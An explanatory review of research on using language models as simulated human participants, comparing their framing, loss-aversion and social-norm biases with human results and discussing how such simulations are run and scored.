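# Language models as simulated humans: how far their cognitive biases match ours

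## The human effects and the idea of a simulated participant

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since about 2022, researchers have also used them as simulated participants, in place of human ones. A psychologist or market researcher describes a study to the model, tells it to answer as a person would, and treats the replies as data. Employers and clinics use the same models to help make decisions about real people, such as which applicant gets an interview or how urgently a patient needs care.

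Cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound judgement, matter to both uses. Psychologists have documented many in people, and language models show some of them too. When a model shows a human bias, the match may be little more than recitation, because the model's training text probably contained the famous experiments and their results (researchers call this training leakage). The match therefore doesn't establish that the model has picked up how people choose, or that it will choose like them in situations nobody has studied yet. And when a model helps to rank job applicants, a bias can harm an applicant even if people share it.

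### Three effects in people

The framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described differently. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The first group, of 152 students, read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group, of 155, read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance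 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. A person can defend either the sure programme or the gamble this way, depending on how cautious they are. But nobody can defend a preference that changes with the wording, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die.

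A single answer also can't show the reversal, because each student saw only one version. The bias appears only as a difference between groups, so testing a language model for it requires many answers to each version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so it is not limited to undergraduates.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose someone offers a coin toss that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails. The toss earns $2.50 on average, yet plenty of people would turn it down. Researchers write the strength of loss aversion as λ, the number by which a person in effect multiplies losses before comparing them with gains. The toss is then worth ½ × 15 − ½ × λ × 10 to that person. This is +2.50 when λ = 1 (no loss aversion), so the person should accept, and −2.50 when λ = 2, so the person refuses.

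Tversky and Kahneman themselves made the slightly weaker observation that people are reluctant to accept a fair toss with equal stakes. Someone who turns down a toss to win $10 or lose $10 because the loss weighs more will presumably also turn down a slightly unequal one, to win $10.50 or lose $10.

A single refusal is still weak evidence, because a general dislike of risk would also produce it. But dislike of risk cannot fully explain people's choices. When Tversky and Kahneman offered only losses, 87% of respondents preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. People who avoid gambles over gains will take them to escape a loss, so researchers estimate λ from a series of choices.

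The last of the three effects is the influence of social norms. A descriptive norm is what most people do, or are said to do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve of. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested descriptive norms on hotel guests who did not know they were in a study. The researchers randomly assigned one of two signs to each of 190 rooms in a hotel in the American Southwest. One sign was a request to reuse towels for the sake of the environment. The other added that almost 75% of guests did so. Reuse was 35.1% with the first sign and 44.1% with the second. In a follow-up experiment, the most effective sign gave the 75% figure for guests who had stayed in the same room. Reuse with that sign was 49.3%, although previous guests in the same room are no better a guide to what to do than guests in other rooms.

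This human benchmark is less reliable than the disease problem. The first towel comparison rests on 433 guests and only just reaches statistical significance. When Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, repeated the study in a German hotel with 724 observations, the norm messages did no better than the plain environmental one (81.9% against 83.7%), and the same-room message did worse than the one about hotel guests in general. More than four in five guests reused their towels anyway, so a norm message could do little to raise the rate. Bohner and Schlüter also describe a study at an American resort in which a descriptive norm changed behaviour only when combined with an injunctive one. Whether a model is human-like therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. A simulated hotel guest who responds to the 75% figure resembles some guests in an Arizona-like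 climate but not those in north-west Germany.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, developers run very large amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust it so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

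To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why one prompt yields different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the disease problem and the words "I choose Programme", the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3. Over a thousand runs, about 700 answers will be A, even though the model has not changed. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. With some models, researchers can also read the two probabilities without sampling.

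Those thousand answers are draws from one distribution, not answers from a thousand people, and only a comparison with human data can show whether that distribution resembles a population's. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) starts from the premise that a person's recorded answer is also only one draw from the answers that person might have given. A model that misses the recorded answer may still represent the person fairly accurately.

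Few people outside research use base models directly. A base model given a question may produce more questions, because text that starts with a question usually continues that way when it comes from a list of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then have people rate its replies and train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. Reasoning models get further training that rewards correct final answers after step-by-step working.

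The rating stage has a known effect on the probabilities, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give for the usual form of this training:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Here the reward is the score a reply earns, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose the base model splits 60–40 between answers A and B, as people might, and raters score B one point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of B by about 7.4, raising its share from 40% to 83%. With β = 0.25, its share rises to 97%. The raters' preference has turned a divided population into a nearly unanimous one.

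Post-training often makes a model worse at imitating people, though not always. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained versions of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on transcripts from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. The post-trained versions predicted people's responses less well in almost every direct comparison. The average decline for models trained to follow instructions was small, with an effect size of 0.11 (about a tenth of a standard deviation), but it grew over successive generations of Qwen.

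Across 120 pairs of models, Shapira and colleagues found that the base version predicted human moves better in games of many rounds, by 213 comparisons to 22, while the post-trained version usually did better on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction training helped on questions where most people give the same answer and hurt where people disagree. The disease problem is a one-off choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so it is closer to the lotteries than to the long games, and a base model would not necessarily simulate a student better.

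### Where the idea came from

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) proposed the Turing Experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for one person in conversation, whereas in a Turing Experiment a model has to reproduce a whole sample of participants in a study whose human results are known. Aher and colleagues wrote the study up as an unfinished record, such as one ending "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was", and let the model supply the next words. They changed the title and surname to create each new participant. Because the classic studies might have been in the model's training text, they wrote new material for three of their four experiments.

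The largest model Aher and colleagues tried reproduced the human findings in three experiments: the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects an offered share of some money; judgements of confusing but grammatical sentences; and Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which participants believe they are giving electric shocks. In the fourth experiment, which asked for estimates of obscure quantities, the newer models did not reproduce the human findings because their answers were too accurate. Most simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues found this "hyper-accuracy distortion" in ChatGPT and GPT-4 but not in earlier models, and suspected that it came from the post-training that makes models more truthful. They also saw that the conflict between improving a model and simulating people could be general.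 A model with no trace of gender differences, for example, could not simulate a study that found them in people.

Political scientists were trying much the same thing with surveys. They gave a model a respondent's race, gender and party, and had it predict the person's vote. A prompt that tells a model what kind of person to answer as is now called a persona prompt. Aher and colleagues thought surveys might be easier to simulate than experiments, because the internet is full of text that links demographics to politics, and because people's behavior in experiments sometimes contradicts what they say.

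Economists came to the idea from theory, where they have long worked out what an imaginary, perfectly rational agent, *Homo economicus*, would do in a given situation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes a language-model counterpart, *Homo silicus*. The researcher gives the model some money, information or preferences, and simulates the situation instead of deducing the outcome. The first draft, from 2023, used GPT-3, and the work has since been redone with dozens of newer models.

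Horton and colleagues argue that simulation could work because models learn about people from two sources. One is ordinary writing, in which people haggle, complain about prices and explain their decisions. The other is social science, including the published account of loss aversion. A model that refuses the coin toss may have learned to do so from either source, and the refusal alone does not show which. This does not worry Horton and colleagues much, because a student who has memorised a general principle can apply it to new problems, and a model may be able to do the same. They still hold that findings about human behaviour need to be confirmed in humans, and they see simulation mainly as a cheap way to pilot a study before running it with people.

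Uses of simulated participants have since become more ambitious. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who build digital twins, each a simulated participant based on one real person's earlier survey answers or interview. They also describe proposals to simulate samples of people who are hard to recruit or who lived in the past, where checking the results against human answers is difficult or impossible.

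### Stand-in and decision-maker

A model should reproduce human errors when it simulates people, but not when it makes decisions. Another problem from Tversky and Kahneman shows how much these requirements can differ. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of people. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and is therefore better whatever happens. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined outcomes of each pair, all of them chose the better one.

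The human-like response, meaning the one most participants give, is clearly worse here than the rational response. About 73% of a simulated sample should choose the bad pair, but a model that advises a pension fund should never choose it. Whether this bias counts as a fault therefore depends on what the model is used for.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model "of" human behaviour from a model "for" human use. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls these roles sampler and solver, and warns against judging a sampler by the standards of a solver. In Andric's simulations, five language-model agents bargained over a regulation for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority would decide any unresolved issues. Without structured notes on the state of the talks, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. Real negotiations of this type in the United States reach full consensus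 about a third of the time.

Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not change how the talks ended. With DeepSeek V3.2, it made the talks look more active. In one scenario, agents softened their positions in 93% of runs and no two runs took the same path, but every run still ended without a deal. Holding out could be a sound strategy when an authority will step in without penalty, but Andric found that simple hand-coded agents following textbook rules for making concessions settled in most runs under the same conditions.

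Training can also make a model respond more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model given extra training on people's choices in experiments. On tasks outside that training, it predicted human responses better than the model it started from. An employer or a clinic would not want this kind of training, because a model that reproduces people's choices can also reproduce their biases.

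## How a simulated experiment is run and scored

To run the disease problem on a language model, a researcher chooses a model, writes a persona prompt, adds one of the problem's two versions, collects many answers, turns the text into data and compares the answers to the two versions. Every step involves choices that can change the result.

### The steps and the choices

A model's name doesn't fully identify it, because a company can update it without renaming it. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used one dated version, the July 2024 release of GPT-4o mini, so that the same model gave every answer.

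The persona prompt can range from nothing to a life story. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of detail on ten models. The first gave the model only the task instructions. The second added that it was taking part in a psychology experiment as a human participant, the third also gave an age, gender and education, and the longest used a short biography with hobbies, routines and family. For nine of the ten models, the prompt with age, gender and education matched human results better than the task instructions alone, although the average gain was small. The biography brought no further improvement on average, because it helped some models and hurt others.

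Results also depend on whether the prompt tells the model to answer as a person or to predict that person's most likely answer. If every kind of student is somewhat more likely to choose the sure programme than the gamble, a model that correctly predicts each student's most likely answer will choose the sure programme every time, and the data will contain no gambles. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared both kinds of request on questions from an international social survey. Accuracy varied with the wording, but with every prompt larger models were more accurate and gained more from detailed profiles.

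The researcher then presents one version of the problem in a fresh conversation, since earlier questions would remain in the text that the model continues. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind HumanStudy-Bench, lists option order and answer format among the details that earlier research found to affect simulated answers. Putting the sure programme first in half of the runs helps to separate a preference for the programme from a preference for whichever option comes first.

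The answer format can also determine whether the model reasons before it chooses. If the prompt allows only a single letter, an ordinary assistant model answers immediately. If the model writes out its working first, it may calculate that both programmes save 200 people on average, which can change its choice. HumanStudy-Bench tells models to be concise and not to explain themselves, but a reasoning model may still work through the problem before it replies.

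Researchers then sample the model's answers at a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, A's share of the answers is 70% at T = 1, about 84% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0. At T = 1.5 it falls to about 64%, and very high temperatures can also make the text incoherent.

Finally, to turn the replies into data, the researcher has to decide what to do with refusals, nonsense and answers in the wrong format. Researchers often drop them, but this can make a simulation look more accurate than it is if the model refuses questions it would have answered badly.

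Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the choice of simulation settings affects the results. He took 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways. The simulations varied the model (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini), the temperature or amount of reasoning, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately. The people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

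Some of this disagreement comes from the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human one. But randomness in the models' output can't explain much of the spread among the simulations, which was just as wide among those run at a temperature of 0.

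Cummins also reran part of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to fill in missing answers from an American election survey. Cummins checked how well the simulated data reproduced the links between answers, such as the link between ideology and vote. In the original study, the simulated links had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. Cummins tried 66 alternative set-ups, of which 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Some of the others failed because the models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race.

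A researcher who tries many set-ups and reports only the best one can therefore make almost any simulation look good. Cummins recommends fixing the goal and the plausible set-ups in advance, using part of the human data to choose the best set-up, and testing it on the rest. In the election survey of 500 people, the set-up that did best on the first half of the data (0.88) still did fairly well on the second (0.80). With the 85 people, the best set-up matched the human correlation almost exactly on the first half, but on the second half it gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.36.

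### An effect of the right direction and the wrong size

In an invented example, a model always picks the sure programme when the options are described as lives saved and never picks it when they are described as deaths. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of the students chose the sure programme with the first wording and 22% with the second. The model's choices shift in the same direction as the students', but by 100 percentage points instead of 50, so the simulated effect is twice as large as the human one.

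The simulated participants' answers also lack the variation found in the students' answers. More than a quarter of the students gambled in the first version, and more than a fifth took the sure programme in the second. No simulated participant did either, so the simulation can't be used to study what kind of person resists the framing effect. Researchers also often express an effect size as the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation within them. This is about 0.50 / 0.43, or 1.2, for the students, but it can't be calculated for the model because the standard deviation is zero.

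More runs won't fix any of this. After 100 identical answers to the first version, a 95% confidence interval for the model's rate of sure choices runs from about 97% to 100%. After 10,000 it runs from 99.97% to 100%. The interval for people, calculated from the 152 students, is about 65% to 79%. The reason is that the error has two parts:

simulated estimate − human rate = (model's rate − human rate) + sampling noise

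Extra runs reduce sampling noise and so give a more precise estimate of how often this model picks the sure programme with this prompt, but they don't reduce the difference between the model and people.

A small number of runs can look more trustworthy than a large one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question to which 40% of people would say yes, while a model says yes 60% of the time. With very few runs, the confidence interval around the model's answer is wide enough to include 40%. By about 18 runs, it has narrowed enough to exclude 40%.

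Huang and colleagues turn this into a measure of quality. They take questions with known human answers and find how many runs they can use before the intervals miss the human averages too often. From that number they estimate how many people's answers would be as informative as the model's. They tested eight models, the newest being GPT-5 mini, from 2025. GPT-4o did best on questions about American public opinion, where it was equivalent to about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, all eight were equivalent to around 20 people or fewer. A set of 10,000 simulated answers may therefore be no more informative than answers from a few dozen people.

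### What the scores measure

Hullman and colleagues review how researchers judge whether a simulation has worked. The crudest test is whether the simulated effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the human one. The invented model passes easily. With enough runs, it would pass even if its effect were ten times too small, because significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the effect. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated study in HumanStudy-Bench the same number of participants as the original. A fair test should also include effects that people don't show, since a model that shows an effect in every test will match every positive result.

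When there are several effects, researchers can correlate the simulated effect sizes with the human ones. This shows whether the effects that are large in people are also large in the model. It doesn't show whether their size is right. Suppose that three human effects measure 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the simulated ones 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every effect has doubled. HumanStudy-Bench uses a stricter measure called concordance:

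concordance = r × 2σₐσₕ / (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²)

Here r is the correlation, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of effect sizes, and the letters a and h mark the simulated and human sets. In the example, concordance is only about 0.48.

Two groups can have the same average even when their answers differ. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as for a model that always answers 3. Measuring the distance between the two distributions reveals the difference. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 2 points in this example. The distance needs a human baseline, because two samples of people also differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance Cummins found between halves of his human sample on the just-world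 questionnaire was 0.05, while the average distance between people and simulations was 0.19.

Accuracy for individuals is the share of answers on which a simulated participant matches the person it represents. This measure can give a higher score to a model that erases the variation between people. The invented model matches 72% of the students in the first version and 78% in the second, or 75% overall, with no information about any of them. A model that answered at random in the correct human proportions would match only about 63%, even though it would reproduce the experiment's results far better.

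People don't always give the same answer twice, so some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. If participants repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and their digital twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85%. Hullman and colleagues report that Joon Sung Park's team reached a relative accuracy of 85% in 2024 with digital twins built from interviews with 1,000 people. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the twins match people's answers. Twins with 51% accuracy would also score 85% if people repeated only 60% of their answers.

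### When one change implies others

Even a careful set-up can produce a misleading effect, because a prompt leaves most of the situation unstated. Gui and Toubia examined this by varying the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal level. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each product at each price, and asked about 1,000 Americans the same questions. People bought less as the price rose, as economists would expect, but the model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

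To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, because expensive items are often sold in expensive shops. But an experiment is meant to change only the price, and here other details changed with it, which statisticians call confounding. A price in a survey can't alter a human participant's last purchase, whereas a simulated customer has no past except what the model supplies, so that past can change along with the price.

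Gui and Toubia trace the problem to a prompt that could mean either of two questions. One is how often customers buy when they come across a price of $8, P(purchase | price). The other is how often they would buy if an experimenter set the price at $8, P(purchase | do(price)). The answers differ, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

Specifying more of the situation can give the added details too much weight. When the prompt for Coca-Cola stated a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and refused otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price, but stating it in the prompt made it seem decisive. Adding personal detail also helped only up to a point. With 14 demographic facts, the average error in the predicted share of buyers was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person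 spends money cut the error to 0.097, but after ten more rounds of additions it rose to 0.193.

Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment to the model instead. Their prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the random draw. This lowered the error for all the GPT models they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Some of the gain may come from a change of role, because the original prompt gave the model the role of a customer, while the new one gave it the role of an expert in predicting customers.

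Describing the design in the prompt can reveal the hypothesis, which is a bigger problem for famous experiments. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants so that they don't act out what they think the study is looking for. A prompt that described the design of the disease experiment would have to mention both wordings, and a model that had read about the framing effect could then report the textbook result. That result may be acceptable for forecasting what an experiment will find, but it is weaker evidence that the model responds to wording as people do.

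### Attempts to standardise the procedure

Two research groups can test the same model on the same experiment and get different results because so many choices are left to them. HumanStudy-Bench is designed to prevent this by holding everything fixed except the model and the persona. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 12 published studies, including Tversky and Kahneman's framing problems, using the original materials, conditions and statistical tests. Software extracted the details from the papers, and human reviewers checked them.

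The main score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. The software first converts each set of results into a probability that the effect exists. If this is 0.99 for people and 0.20 for the model, the agreement is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80, or about 0.21. The full version also penalises effects in the wrong direction. The average across the ten models was about 0.40, and the best result was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt that gave age, gender and education. On individual tests, models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost completely.

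Effect sizes matched less well. The highest concordance was 0.265, from Claude Haiku 4.5, but Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect repetition with people would score about 0.93. Some models got the overall scale of the effects about right, but none reliably predicted which effects would be larger than others (the correlation never exceeded 0.31). That is a serious weakness for a company using simulations to pick the most promising of several advertisements.

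Changing the temperature of one model, Gemma 4 26b, did not consistently improve its match with humans. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model, which was meant to make the simulated population more varied, made the match worse. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but several of the ten were small or low-cost versions such as Haiku, Flash and Nano, so this is weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

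Liu and colleagues also checked whether recognising a study explained success. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source of a well-known experiment on blame and intention every time, while GPT OSS 120b did so only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced its result almost perfectly. Both usually recognised a game about trust but failed to reproduce its result, so recognition is not enough for success. The check doesn't rule out training leakage, because a model may have absorbed a result without being able to identify the source.

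*Executable Human Study Programs*, by the same researchers, turns a published study into a computer program that others can inspect and rerun. The program's two basic commands are "Show", which presents information to simulated participants, and "Ask", which puts a question to them and collects the answers. For the disease problem, the program divides the participants into two groups and asks each group its own version. It can also control whether a participant's earlier answers remain in view for later questions. Every run records the settings, the full text the model received, its raw reply and the data extracted from that reply, so a reader can trace an odd result to a refusal or a misread answer.

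Liu and colleagues had 12 social scientists try the system on studies they knew well. All of them rebuilt and ran their study, but the software flagged 98 points for them to check, between 4 and 15 per study. In one of the developers' examples, a classic study of how an arbitrary number sways people's estimates, the software could not read some of those numbers from a scanned table, so a person had to enter them. Published papers often omit or obscure details needed to rerun a study, and a simulation that fills the gaps with guesses no longer tests the original experiment. The trial tested whether researchers could use the system, not whether the simulated answers resembled human ones, and the participants stressed that such answers cannot replace human evidence.

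## Framing effects and sensitivity to wording

Early tests of framing in language models used textbook problems. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic tasks from cognitive psychology and found that its choices, like people's, depended on whether a problem described gains or losses. GPT-3 was released in 2020, and its training text may well have included those problems. More recent studies use newer models and add scenarios that differ from the textbook ones.

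### Gains and losses in newer models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four scenarios: the disease problem and three others about a reserve fund, a storm that threatened municipal equipment, and a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third of what was at risk, while the gamble would keep everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the researchers randomised the order of the options. The table compares the models' averages over the four scenarios with the results from Tversky and Kahneman's students, who saw only the disease problem.

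| | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |

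Every model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's, and four of the six models shifted more than the students did. Four models also took the safe option in at least 97% of runs when the options were worded as gains, so their answers varied far less than the students'.

The last column comes from runs in which the model could first read four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o mini's grew slightly. GPT-4.1's gap could have narrowed even if the model was as sensitive to wording as before, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The safe option already had nearly all the choices under the gain wording, so making it look better could raise its share only under the loss wording. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that more detailed prompts reduced most of the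 eight biases it tested, including framing, but by 14.9% at most.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. Students who opened no cards or one card chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios, while those who opened more cards showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence about people, because the students chose how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios.

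All six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which may have strongly affected their choices. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The large gaps in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a reasoning model of late 2026 would choose.

Framing can also affect advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability either as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets, though rarely from "yes" to "no". The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and another 681 sets went from "yes" to "uncertain". Human raters who did not know which wording the model had seen rated the risk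 conveyed by the answers at 3.51 out of 5 for the loss wording and 3.24 for the gain wording. A test that allowed only yes or no could have missed or exaggerated the effect, because it would have turned each "uncertain" into a "yes" or a "no".

### The textbook problem and new scenarios

A model that had only memorised the disease problem should show the framing effect there and lose it elsewhere. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports something like this for Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In the original framing problem, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an edited scenario, it lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human effect. Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times in the edited scenario, so counting only its choices would have shown no effect. These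 results cover only one model and one edit.

Chandramouli and Gernand's results suggest otherwise. The disease problem was one of four equally weighted scenarios, so a model that reversed its choice completely there and ignored the wording in the other three would have had an average gap of 25 points. All six gaps were larger than that, though Gemini's was only slightly larger. Framing effects in these models must therefore extend beyond the disease problem. However, the other scenarios used the same numbers, so a model could have treated them as versions of the same problem.

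People's answers also vary with the scenario. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models and found that the description of the situation affected how risky their choices were. It cites work by David Mandel on how people read the numbers in the disease problem. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is not comparing equal outcomes, and Mandel found that the classic effect largely disappears once researchers allow for such readings. The paper also cites a study by Hermanns and Kokot in which participants in seven European countries were more cautious in health scenarios than in equivalent ones about a bomb. A model whose framing effect changes between scenarios may therefore still resemble people, but checking this requires human answers to the same new scenarios.

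### Bias after an easy or a demanding conversation

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make a choice while talking to a chatbot. Of these, 548 faced a framing problem and 1,100 took a test of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. A companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), examines the same 1,100 people more closely, so the two papers' samples are not independent.

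Before the choice, half of the participants had a simple conversation with yes-or-no questions on topics such as music. The rest had a complex conversation in which the chatbot described a series of artists in terms of one another (the third played as many shows as the second and earned half as much as the first), asked which artist they preferred, and told them to remember the details of the fourth. The complex conversation raised people's ratings of mental demand by about one standard deviation. Psychologists expect such a load to strengthen some biases because it leaves less capacity for careful thought.

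Pilli and Nallur then created a simulated participant for each person, giving the model the person's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. They tried three persona prompts. The simplest told the model that it was a participant in a study, another asked it to answer as naturally as a human would in everyday life, and the third told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases.

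They measured effects with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Cohen's h is 0 when the two proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 100% and the other 0%. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem gives an h of about 1.05. The table shows GPT-4.1's answers to the three framing problems under the plainest prompt.

| Problem | People, simple talk | People, complex talk | GPT-4.1, simple talk | GPT-4.1, complex talk |
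|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue from a tunnel, as lives saved or lost | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Restaurants, with distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Car or public transport, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |

Only the tunnel problem closely follows the disease problem. The transport problem adds information instead of redescribing the same outcomes, so it does not strictly test framing. On both the tunnel and transport problems, GPT-4.1's effect was several times as large as the human one. Part of the difference probably comes from running the model at temperature 0, which turns a moderate preference into a unanimous one.

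Pilli and Nallur counted in how many of 12 cases, covering all six problems in both kinds of conversation, a model matched people on whether a bias was present. GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 cases with either of the milder prompts. With the prompt that required bias, it matched them in 7, only one more than a model would match by showing a bias every time. GPT-5 matched them in only 4 cases with the plainest prompt.

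The models did worse at reproducing the effect of mental load. After the complex conversation, people showed larger effects on both the tunnel and transport problems, while GPT-4.1 showed a larger effect on the tunnel problem but a smaller one on the transport problem. Pilli and Nallur correlated the changes in people with the changes in each model across the six problems. The correlation for GPT-4.1 was 0.60 with the milder prompts and 0.77 when it was told to be biased, while the correlation for GPT-5 was −0.77 with the plainest prompt. With only six problems, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level.

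The human pattern that the models missed is uncertain. Each framing problem had only about 44 people per condition, so the rise on the tunnel problem is about 1.7 standard errors and the rise on the transport problem about 1.1. Chance could explain either. Pilli and Nallur report both as significant, but their test uses confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for groups of this size. For one of the status quo problems, the first paper gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.96 for the effect in people, while the main human results in the companion paper give 0.43 to 1.15 for the same choices.

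A more serious problem is that the published effect size for the status quo results can miss the bias. Pilli and Nallur found a bias when people divided a road-safety budget and when they chose between two college jobs, but none when they chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment. Yet after the simple conversation, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk investment if they already held it, and only 22% chose it if they already held the high-risk one. The effect size misses this because it compares the share who stayed with the moderate-risk investment (74%) with the share who stayed with the high-risk one (78%). Equally strong tendencies to stay with each investment cancel out in this comparison, so the effect size mostly shows which option people prefer.

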